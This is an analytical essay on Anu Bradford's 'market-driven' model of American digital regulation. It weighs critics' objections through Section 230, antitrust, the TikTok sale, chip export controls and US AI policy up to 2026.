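# Anu Bradford's market-driven model of American digital regulation

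## The three models of digital regulation in Digital Empires

The market-driven model is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way the United States governs digital technology. In her account, American lawmakers leave most decisions about online speech, personal data and new products to markets and technology companies. She defines the model by comparison with China's state-driven model, in which the party-state uses technology for economic growth and political control, and the European Union's rights-driven model, in which regulators restrain companies to protect fundamental rights, democracy and fair markets.

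Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, wrote *The Brussels Effect* (2020) about how European rules spread beyond Europe. In *Digital Empires* (2023), she asks which of the three approaches will prevail in the contest for global influence. She uses "digital empire" to mean a power that can spread its technology, companies or rules beyond its borders. The metaphor refers more to the informal empires of the twentieth century, which exercised economic, military and cultural power over foreign societies, than to older empires that governed territory.

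### What each model protects

Bradford puts free speech, the free internet and incentives to innovate at the centre of the American model. People who hold this view trust companies and are wary of government. They expect intervention to make markets work worse. They also object on political grounds, whatever the economic effects, because they expect it to erode individual liberty. Bradford calls this combination techno-libertarian. The laws she cites as examples include Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Even techno-libertarians make one important exception, leaving national security to the state.

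The Chinese leadership wants technological dominance, but it also wants social harmony and control over what citizens say to one another. For years regulators were lenient with private technology firms, and in return the firms monitored and controlled their users on the party's behalf. Then the leadership decided that the largest firms had grown too powerful, and it used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent. Bradford sees no change of model, because the aim in both periods was state control. This reading is plausible, but European regulators also bring antitrust cases against large platforms, so it depends on classifying policies by their purpose, which is harder to observe than the fines a government imposes.

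European lawmakers start from a longer list of rights, including free speech, privacy and human dignity, which they try to balance against each other. They also want the gains from the digital economy to be divided fairly. In Bradford's telling, Europeans worry more that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy than that governments do not understand technology, a common American objection. They therefore turn to legislation, and they intend the resulting rights to protect people from the state as well as from companies, which distinguishes European intervention from the Chinese kind.

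### Influence abroad, and two kinds of battle

American influence spreads through American companies. In an essay drawn from the book, Bradford notes that Google had more than 86% of the world's search market in 2023, even though China bans it. Chinese influence depends more on the networks and data centres that Chinese firms build in other countries. China's Export-Import Bank lent Pakistan $124.7 million and waived most of the interest, and in return Pakistan chose Huawei to supply its 5G network without competitive bidding.

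The EU has few technology giants of its own and exerts its influence through rules, which Bradford calls the Brussels Effect. A large company that wants access to the European market has to meet European standards there. If maintaining a looser version of its product for other markets would cost more than selling one version everywhere, the company will apply the strictest rule worldwide, which is usually the European one. Foreign governments may then copy the law. Bradford's main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016. Meta chose to extend the GDPR's protections to all of its then 2.2 billion users, and most of the nearly 150 countries with privacy laws have written laws that resemble it.

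Whether a company extends EU rules worldwide depends on the cost of running two versions of its product. In *Who's Rulin' Who?*, the Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen (2024) points out that this cost is high for hardware and low for online services. When the EU required a standard charging port, Apple changed its devices worldwide. But a platform can cheaply show one set of privacy options in Paris and another in Denver, and Cohen finds no meaningful change in privacy policies for users outside Europe. She and Bradford examine many of the same companies. Meta's announcement and Cohen's finding can both be true only if the announcement changed little in practice.

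Bradford distinguishes between vertical battles, which governments fight against technology companies, and horizontal battles, which they fight against each other. Congress's order in April 2024 that the Chinese company ByteDance sell the video app TikTok or face a ban was a vertical battle. American limits on chip exports to China, and China's limits on raw materials in response, are part of a horizontal battle.

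Bradford adds that vertical battles can turn into horizontal ones. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2025) accepts this for European taxes on American technology firms, which led to negotiations over an international tax treaty. He rejects it for the disputes between America and China over chips and 5G, where governments faced each other from the start. A newer case, described in *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires* (Tuchtfeld 2025), supports Bradford's point. The second Trump administration adopted American companies' quarrels with European regulators and threatened to answer European penalties as if they were tariffs.

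In a 2023 interview with geopolitique.eu, *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy*, Bradford said that Americans were increasingly unhappy with the market-driven approach, but that competition with other powers limited how far the US government could change it.

### A central tendency

Bradford acknowledges that all three governments sometimes depart from their models. Markets do not always prevail in the United States, the Chinese state does not control everything, and European regulators sometimes put other aims ahead of users' rights. Huq shows that Bradford's list of exceptions is fairly long. The US government funds technology firms, and Presidents Trump and Biden were more willing to protect domestic firms than Reagan, Clinton or Bush had been. China has a strict privacy law, and its digital industry grew partly on venture capital from Silicon Valley. Greece, Hungary and Spain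 have used spyware against political opponents.

Huq describes Bradford's model as a central tendency, meaning what a jurisdiction mostly does, so one subsidy or one ban does not refute it. This makes the claim more reasonable but also harder to disprove, because a defender can call any contrary fact an exception. However, Bradford also writes that when governments face a hard trade-off, each tends to fall back on its own founding principle, which for Americans means limiting intervention. Critics can test that claim. Easy cases provide little evidence, but a run of hard cases in which Washington chose to intervene would count against her.

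### One app under three legal systems

Suppose a weather app records where its users go and sells the records to data brokers, companies that trade in personal information.

The United States has no general federal privacy law to limit the market-driven model. On April 22, 2026, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, call the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. It would let people opt out of the sale of their data (Mayer Brown, *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act*, 2026). At a hearing in June, committee chairman Brett Guthrie defended the bill in terms that fit the market-driven model: "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate." By September, experts thought any such law was highly unlikely to pass in 2026 (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely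 in 2026*, 2026). Democrats then won Congress in November, and in Rijo's view this upended the Republican plan to override state privacy laws (*Democrats win Congress*, 2026).

So the app's duties depend on where its users live. Supporters of the federal bill counted 22 states with privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), which also reported Guthrie's remark. California's law is stronger than most, but Cohen notes that users there must still opt out if they don't want their data shared. Some state legislators want to go much further. In June 2026, the Massachusetts House voted 146–0 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data outright, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026).

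The market-driven model makes an exception for national security. Federal law bars data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive personal data to firms controlled by a foreign adversary. Congress also singled out TikTok because its owner was Chinese, though many other apps collect and sell personal data. This exception fits awkwardly with the rest of the model. Huq cites research by Aynne Kokas, the author of *Trafficking Data*, who found that large amounts of personal information have reached China through the lightly regulated American data market itself.

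In the EU, the same app comes under the GDPR. In Cohen's comparison with California, the difference is that European users have enforceable rights to limit what a company collects and does with their data, and that regulators can require companies to design privacy into their products. The company may send the data abroad only to places with adequate legal protection. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements that allowed transfers to the United States, because American security agencies had broad access to data in private hands. But the GDPR does not govern the police and security services of EU member states, and Bradford reports the complaint that enforcement is weak and companies still exploit personal data.

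China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on November 1, 2021, limits what the owner of a weather app may do with users' location records. Users have far less protection against the state because, according to Bradford, Chinese technology firms have monitored their users on the Communist Party's behalf, and the government tolerates little dissent from these firms. The app's owner could therefore face strict rules about selling location records while the authorities could still obtain them.

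American agencies also access private data, as the European judges complained. Bradford pointed out in 2023 that American companies had at times resisted surveillance demands by complying minimally and fighting them in court. Tuchtfeld believes the companies have since stopped resisting. If he is right, the contrast Bradford drew with China on this point is now weaker.

### The countries off the map

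Several reviewers complain that three empires are too few. Cohen proposes India as a fourth. In 2016 its telecom regulator rejected Facebook's offer of free access to a set of apps that Facebook had chosen. India has also stayed out of China's Digital Silk Road, a programme to build digital infrastructure abroad, and has banned more than 300 Chinese apps. The government has built a biometric identity system, Aadhaar, and a set of shared software tools, the India Stack, on which public agencies and private firms run payments and other services. Cohen sees in India's approach a European concern for privacy and inclusion, Chinese-style control of content, and an American preference for home-grown enterprise.

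Tuchtfeld adds Brazil, where judges have done what legislators and regulators do elsewhere. Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the removal of thousands of social media posts, in some cases worldwide, and banned the platform X from the country when it did not comply. Huq argues that Bradford treats African states as objects of Chinese power without agency, even though the African Union has had a convention on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, since 2014. He finds the same problem in most writing on the subject.

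Bradford says that all three of her models contain something of markets, state and rights, so a mixed system is not in itself a counterexample. India is harder to fit into her scheme because no one element clearly dominates. It also begins to meet her own test for an empire, because its influence reaches Europe. Tuchtfeld points to the EuroStack and the Deutschland-Stack, European projects that take the India Stack as their reference.

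These objections don't affect Bradford's description of the United States, which could be accurate whether there are three empires or five, but they do challenge her forecast. She expects countries that abandon the American model to align with either the Chinese or the European one, and she lists Brazil among those that increasingly emulate European rules. If Brazil and India are developing their own approaches, countries could leave the American model without adopting either of the others.

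### Companies against states

The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) credits Bradford with capturing the geopolitical moment but suggests that the most important divide may be between public and private power rather than between digital empires. It notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, although the field began in publicly funded universities. Government lawyers who try to apply antitrust law are outmatched.

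Leblond (2024), in *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires*, praises Bradford for treating vertical battles between governments and companies as just as important as horizontal ones between governments, since books on geopolitics tend to look only at governments. Cohen thinks Bradford treats the state as challenged but essentially unchanged, when digital technology has changed how states govern. Regulators now rely on technical standards, outside auditors and companies' own compliance systems, and in practice much of this amounts to self-regulation without effective public oversight.

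In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* ("How technology is reshaping the world order"), an essay in the journal *Politique étrangère*, Bradford (2026) acknowledges the scale of technology companies' power. The six largest American technology companies earned about $500 billion in profit in 2024, and Ukraine's army depends on satellites that Elon Musk controls for its battlefield communications. But she argues that companies still cannot complete a merger that the authorities oppose or refuse to pay a digital tax. If a government bans an AI system, the developer must comply or leave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once hinted that the company might stay out of the EU because of its rules, but took it back within days. Bradford also cites the political scientist Stephen Walt, who asked whether Facebook or France will still be here in a hundred years.

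Bradford argues that governments often lack the will to regulate. American technology companies have so far fended off binding regulation by convincing legislators that they are indispensable in the race against China.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that states have become helpless. But if companies can talk a government out of using its powers, they are partly responsible for its lack of will, and the divide between public and private power also exists within the state. Di Stefano (2025), in *Tech Companies in the Digital Wars*, shows how this can work. Mark Zuckerberg called for regulation in 2018, when Meta's reputation was poor. In January 2025, he announced he would work with President Trump to push back against foreign governments that were "going after American companies". In her reading, firms side with whichever government helps them in their own fights.

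A government's power to compel companies does not settle Cohen's point either. It can order the weather app to stop collecting locations, and the company will obey or leave. But machine-learning systems can use other people's data to infer much of what a user has declined to share, and the transparency reports that platforms publish are too superficial for a regulator to determine whether this is happening.

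## How the American model works, and whether the state stays out

The market-driven model has an economic rationale, innovation, and a political one, liberty. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) disputes the belief that regulation slows innovation, but thinks that belief explains why American lawmakers have hesitated to regulate technology companies.

In Bradford's account, the American model valued the free market as a means to economic and political freedom. She thinks the model has largely failed by its own standard, because a few giant companies now dominate the market and online disinformation has damaged elections.

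### Section 230

Both reasons appear in the text of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 to solve a problem created by two court decisions. In 1991 a federal court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it did not review what it carried. In 1995 a New York court ruled that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post because it did moderate its message boards. A company that removed some bad posts therefore risked liability for those it missed, and the safest policy was to remove none. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote the amendment that ended this "moderator's dilemma", as Inserra (2026) describes in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute.

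Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. They also may not hold it liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. States cannot enforce laws that conflict with these rules. Congress also said it wanted to keep the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

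Suppose someone posts a YouTube video that falsely accuses a local builder of fraud. The builder can sue the person who made the video, but not YouTube for hosting it. If YouTube instead removes a video whose accusation is true, the person who made it will probably have no case against YouTube either. As Bradford puts it, the company is free to remove the content or leave it up. Sylvain (2021) adds that courts have read Section 230 broadly and generally dismiss complaints before discovery, when a plaintiff could demand internal documents, so the public seldom learns from these lawsuits what a company knew.

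Section 230's protection from liability does not cover material that a company creates itself, and it does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress also removed this protection for some sex trafficking claims.

Section 230 is also less distinctively American than it looks. Huq points out that Bradford herself finds European law's protections for platforms largely similar, but says so only late in the book, far from her main discussion of Section 230. He considers this an uneven way to compare the two systems. But a European host loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly, while an American host can usually ignore a complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 widened this gap by adding duties on harmful speech and targeted advertising, though Huq doubts that regulators will enforce them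 well.

Inserra wants Congress to keep Section 230 strong. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, Bradford thought meaningful reform was unlikely, but she insists that this is a political choice, because Congress gave the companies their freedom and could take it back.

### Antitrust

American antitrust law, which restrains monopolies, has always applied to technology companies, but the authorities rarely used it against them after the Microsoft case that began in 1998. In *What is at Stake if Antitrust Regulation Fails?*, Bradford called the government's antitrust powers "long-dormant" in 2023. By then, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun to use them against Google, Meta and Microsoft.

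Bradford doubted that the courts would support antitrust action against tech companies. American judges remain influenced by the Chicago school, which holds that government should intervene only when a monopoly harms consumers, typically through higher prices. Such harm is hard to show when a search engine is free. Her doubts have proved about half right. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's case against Meta.

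Congress did less than the courts. In 2020, after a sixteen-month investigation, a House report concluded that Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had engaged in monopolistic behaviour. Several bills followed, including the American Innovation and Choice Online Act of 2021, but they stalled. Bradford blames lobbying, disagreement between the parties about how to regulate, and fear of losing ground to China.

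Lenient American enforcement may explain less of Google's dominance than the contrast in fines between Europe and the United States suggests. The European Commission fined Google more than €8 billion in three cases over a decade, but critics whom Bradford cites say the fines hardly reduced its dominance.

### The internet freedom agenda

From Clinton's presidency through Obama's, American officials urged other governments to follow the American approach by not regulating online commerce or censoring what people read and write online. This "internet freedom agenda" helped American companies enter foreign markets and served a foreign policy that aimed to spread democracy after the Cold War.

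Bradford takes both free speech and trade seriously as motives, but Cohen thinks she gives too little weight to trade. American negotiators pushed much harder for the free flow of data across borders than for free speech, and the United States has signed trade agreements with many more countries than the EU has approved for transfers of personal data. Cohen thinks these agreements make the American approach more durable than Bradford suggests, because they bind even governments that no longer admire Silicon Valley.

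Bradford argues that the success of the American internet freedom agenda led to its undoing. American platforms became so powerful abroad that democratic governments began to regulate them and authoritarian governments tightened their control. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the US government ran extensive surveillance operations, often with the help of technology companies. His revelations allowed authoritarian leaders to call American talk of internet freedom hypocritical.

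Washington has since abandoned part of the agenda. In October 2023 the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, dropped long-standing American opposition to data localization, rules that require companies to keep data inside a country. Huq presumes that the government had come to see the value of hoarding data. Cohen reports that supporters of the change were asking for room to pass domestic laws on monopolies, consumer privacy and children's safety. If Cohen is right, American officials had started to see their trade policy as an obstacle to regulation at home.

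### From permissive rules to private power

Bradford argues that these rules allowed successful platforms to become enormous. The companies faced little liability for users' posts, few limits on collecting data and lenient antitrust enforcement. By 2022, 40% of the world's population had a Facebook account. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, carries 100 billion messages a day. At that size, a company's internal policies work much like public rules. Its staff decide what billions of people may post, and its advertising business depends on tracking what they do. One of Bradford's central worries is that the companies are "the true digital empires".

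Bradford then lists the model's harms. In Myanmar, military and radical Buddhist groups used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and to call for genocide. Meta admitted in 2018 that it had failed to remove the posts. During the Brexit campaign, Facebook's algorithms amplified the more emotional messages of the Leave side. Bradford also cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, which followed a social media campaign claiming that the election had been stolen.

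Some of these cases support Bradford's argument better than others. Myanmar is strong evidence that a company can do great damage without being held accountable. But American liability law was only part of the reason, since Myanmar's authorities were unlikely to force Facebook to remove posts by their own military. Britain was still an EU member during its 2016 referendum, so European rules had not prevented the harm there either. The First Amendment protects many false political statements, so repealing Section 230 would not make platforms liable for them.

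Bradford claims that American law let a certain kind of business emerge and thrive, and that the harms followed wherever the business went. This is plausible, and it does not require American law to be the only cause. But it makes the American model responsible for a condition that enabled the harms, which other governments could have changed within their own borders and mostly did not until recently.

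### Regulating companies and building an industry

The dispute over Bradford's description conflates regulating companies' conduct with supporting or directing the industry, although a government can do a great deal of one and very little of the other. Regulating conduct includes making companies liable for users' posts or limiting the data they collect. Supporting or directing the industry includes paying for research, subsidising factories or deciding who may own a company.

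Bradford writes that the American government "stays out of the way". Huq's main objection is that the government has long supported the technology industry. Military spending gave rise to Silicon Valley, and federal money paid for research and development there for decades. Tax credits and government purchases helped Apple develop and promote the iPhone. Since the 1970s Washington has funded joint research centres for universities and industry, and it has a separate research programme for small businesses. In recent decades corporate laboratories have become less important and federally funded ones more so.

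Computer chips are his most recent example. In 2023 factories in Taiwan, mostly owned by TSMC, made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In 2020 the first Trump administration brokered a deal for TSMC to build a plant in Arizona. Congress went much further in 2022, under Biden, with the CHIPS and Science Act. The act provided about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, including $2 billion for the older types of chip used in cars and weapons. It also created a 25% tax credit for companies that invest in making chips or the equipment for them.

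The government has also used the companies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency conducted surveillance without warrants by exploiting the passage of most of the world's internet traffic through the United States. In 2021 the Commerce Department pressed TSMC into handing over information about its customers, including some in China. Huq takes these episodes from *Underground Empire* (2023) by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman and finds them hard to reconcile with a government that believes in leaving markets alone.

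Bradford concedes many of the facts. She has said that early funding for American technology came from the defence industry, and she told geopolitique.eu that the market-driven model "has never existed in a pure form". In the book she describes American subsidies as decentralized and therefore consistent with the country's preference for markets, and she presents the CHIPS Act as part of an international subsidy race. Huq replies that "decentralized" is the wrong word for decades of extensive funding for what are in effect national champions, and that calling it a race makes a long-standing American practice look like a response to other countries.

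Bradford's reply is convincing for research grants, because many agencies award them and companies then decide what to build with the results. It is less convincing for the CHIPS Act, under which a single department, Commerce, chose which factories to fund. She could have made a better defence by pointing out that a subsidy for a chip factory doesn't limit what a social media company may publish or collect. Huq's evidence about money therefore does little to undermine her description of how Washington treats companies' conduct.

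Huq also complains that many of Bradford's examples come from the years between the end of the Cold War and the financial crisis of 2008. He thinks she has mistaken an unusual period for the American character. This is a serious problem for any claim about deep national instincts, but less so for a description of current law, because Section 230 is still in force thirty years after Congress passed it.

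### Markets that the law makes

Cohen disputes a part of Bradford's description that Huq's history does not challenge, the claim that American law simply defers to private business. She argues that the law actively supervises markets by defining them, granting companies immunity and keeping the idea of unlawful conduct narrow. She calls this practice neoliberalism and is surprised that Bradford's account of American policy does not use the word.

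Section 230 illustrates Bradford's point. Without it, courts would apply ordinary defamation law to online services, and some would lose in court. Congress passed it to prevent this, overriding state law. Repealing it would mean less federal law but more legal risk for companies. The companies depend on a statute here, so framing the choice as regulation or no regulation is confusing.

Bradford is closer to this view than Cohen allows, since she also says that lawmakers freed the companies by passing laws like Section 230. The two would probably agree on what the provision does, but Cohen's account better explains why companies that distrust government lobby it so hard. The immunity Section 230 grants is also worth a great deal of money to them, so it is support for the industry as well as restraint in regulating it.

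The state also does not stay out entirely. Federal law protects children's data, and in August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle with the Justice Department over children's privacy, according to Business Standard's *TikTok reaches $400 mn settlement with US DOJ over children's privacy* (2026).

### The forced sale of TikTok

TikTok also presents a harder case for Bradford, because this one involves speech. The law of April 2024 gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on January 17, 2025. Huq finds the Court strikingly indifferent to the obvious danger that a government could cite data security against any platform to control what appears on it.

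President Trump, who had first ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok in 2020, then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration negotiated. The deal closed on January 22, 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together hold 45% of the new joint venture, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold almost a third, and ByteDance kept nearly 20%. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think TikTok earns from American advertising in a year.

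The price is less surprising given what ByteDance gave up. The joint venture handles data security and content moderation, but TikTok's existing American entities keep the advertising, marketing and e-commerce, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). The venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and is to retrain it on American users' data, with Oracle checking compliance. Gordon (2026) observes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years ago. In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained in a letter to the venture's president that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards against Chinese manipulation of the algorithm.

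The government also expects investors to pay it about $10 billion for the TikTok deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *US to Receive $10 Billion Fee for TikTok Deal, WSJ Reports* (2026). They had already paid $2.5 billion when the deal closed, according to Engadget's *Trump administration will reportedly get $10 billion for brokering the TikTok deal*.

The model's exception for national security covers part of this, though Bradford wrote in 2023 that attempts to ban the app were hard to reconcile with American rhetoric about internet freedom. The exception does not cover the fee, because a payment for brokering a sale does not protect anyone's data. Congress also decided who could own this app rather than setting general limits on what video apps may collect or recommend, so the law directs an industry much more than it regulates conduct.

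Bradford could treat even this as an exception to a central tendency, and Huq grants that she can fairly ask critics for a better model. But if "market-driven" means that the American state seldom funds or steers its technology industry, the record of subsidies already refutes her. The evidence so far mostly supports her if the term means that the federal government seldom restricts what technology companies do to their users and competitors, though a federal law that made platforms legally responsible for what they host or recommend would count heavily against her.

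## American AI policy from 2022 to 2026, tested against the model

Bradford applied the market-driven model to AI in her June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Congress had passed no substantive AI law by then, and companies were free to ignore the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House had published in October 2022. Bradford concluded that Washington trusted the companies to regulate themselves. She attributed this to optimism about technology and to competition with China, which had made regulation "an afterthought".

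Two years later she qualified this. In *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, Bradford (2025) still said that the American model gives governments "a trivial role" and leaves AI governance to technology companies, but later in the talk she mentioned export controls, investment restrictions and subsidy races, and said that the United States was "playing Beijing's game". Both remarks can be true if they describe different parts of American policy, so each part of the model needs its own test.

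### Light regulation from Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to general federal regulation of AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2024) found "a surprising degree of convergence" among the order, the EU's AI Act and China's rules, because all three governments aimed to prevent misuse without holding back innovation.

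The convergence did not last. Biden had acted without Congress, so Trump could revoke the order alone, and he did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In July his administration promised to cut regulation further in its AI Action Plan. Bradford responded in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025). She thought Trump was convinced that the benefits of American supremacy in AI outweighed the risks of leaving the technology ungoverned.

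The plan is good evidence for her claim that Americans fall back on limited intervention when the trade-off is hard.

### The states legislate anyway

Republicans in Washington have had less success in restraining the states. In May 2025 they tried to ban all state regulation of AI for ten years. The attempt failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. She said Congress couldn't block state laws before it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. The AI Now Institute notes a threat later that year to add similar limits to the annual defence bill.

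In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Around the beginning of June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill proposed federal rules for AI and a temporary suspension of some state laws.

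Bradford can fairly count these efforts as support for her model, since they aim to keep regulation light. But California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable ones. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A month later the state adopted SB 243, the first state-level attempt to regulate chatbots.

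The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the laws of three states together create a regime comparable to the EU's AI Act. A developer normally sells the same model everywhere, so a safety rule in one large state can affect users in all fifty, which makes the finding more plausible. A commentary in the Dhaka Courier describes American AI law as "a decentralized patchwork, not a regulatory vacuum".

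When someone at Bradford's keynote asked whether states could take the lead, she answered "Absolutely" and pointed to California's privacy law. She added that companies dislike following different rules in different states and would prefer a single federal law, which might be weaker than the state laws it replaced. Her model therefore describes the federal government better than the country as a whole.

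### Rules that companies write for themselves

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, in which they name the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. According to the AI Now Institute, the vast majority of work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry. Even the government's AI Safety Institute developed some of its testing standards with companies such as Scale AI.

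On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. No federal law required Anthropic's delay, and the company could have ended it at any time without penalty. The delay was self-regulation as Bradford describes it, applied to one of the largest decisions an AI company makes.

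In June 2026 Anthropic also asked for stronger regulation, saying that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent statutory process, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). So the federal government has relied on self-regulation even when a leading company asked it to legislate.

### Free speech and federal purchasing

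Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), groups it with orders that largely concerned deregulation, which is odd because this order added a condition to federal contracts.

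The best defence of the order is that the government, like any customer, may decide what to buy, and companies can still sell whatever models they like to everyone else. But a company that builds one model for all its customers has a reason to adjust it for the largest, and private users then get the adjusted version. Free speech is central to Bradford's model because Americans distrust official control of what people say. An official standard of neutrality is hard to reconcile with that distrust, even if it binds only companies that sell to the government.

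### Chips

The federal government has intervened most consistently in AI hardware. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions covered every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses, and applied to chips made in other countries with American technology, as the Center for a New American Security explains in *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023).

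In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule on AI exports. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) describes the United States as one of the first countries to regulate AI in this way. The controls also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it.

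Trump's Commerce Department rescinded Biden's rules but later blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then lobbied the president in person. He argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips, and Trump dropped the ban, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Since November 19, 2026, however, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, which closes a way around the export controls.

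In the Guardian article *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, Alanoca and Lévesque (2025) use controls like these to dispute the usual account of American policy, concluding that deregulation is mostly a myth. They argue that the US government leaves applications such as chatbots alone but intervenes heavily in AI's building blocks, which include chips, data centres and models.

Alanoca and Lévesque are right that anyone who looks only at chatbots will miss most of what Washington does on AI. But "iron grip" is too strong for a policy that one chief executive could persuade the president to drop. Their argument also depends on a broad meaning of regulation. Chip controls limit who can buy American technology, but they don't protect Americans from biased hiring algorithms or chatbots that harm children. Bradford's claim about light regulation is mainly about protections like these, and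 Alanoca and Lévesque agree with her that the federal government provides few of them.

### Shares, land and loans

In August 2025 the federal government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. The money came from the CHIPS Act, which Congress had designed to provide grants and loans. A month earlier the Pentagon had paid $400 million for 15% of MP Materials, the largest American producer of rare earths, and become its largest shareholder. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's products and promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years at twice the market rate.

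These figures come from *The Big AI State* (Chen 2026), a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society. Chen argues that the Trump administration is building an industry, and that calling its policy deregulation misses this. He describes three methods: reducing the risk of building data centres, helping American companies build them abroad, and buying shares in suppliers.

Some of the support barely appears in the federal budget. The Energy Department has chosen four of its own sites for AI data centres, and exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the government an estimated $19 billion in 2025. The export programme offers selected companies government loans and insurance for projects abroad, and officials may make this help conditional on the host country's regulation being friendly to American AI. Bradford says the United States exports its model through private companies,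 but under this programme the state would be paying to spread it.

Chen's argument is more limited than his title. He calls the sums of public money "modest" for now. The government took no seats on Intel's board, and apart from barring MP Materials from buying back its shares, it has shown little interest in using its stakes to change how companies behave. Chen suspects that officials could still get their way by threatening to sell the stakes.

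Like Huq's history of subsidies, this evidence concerns support for an industry rather than limits on companies' conduct. Some of it even supports Bradford's claim about light regulation, because the administration helps data centres partly by exempting them from environmental review.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic is harder to fit into Bradford's model, because it began with a company's own rules. Anthropic's contracts barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the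 court's opinion.

Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Contractors also may not use them for Pentagon work.

Two courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from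 performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

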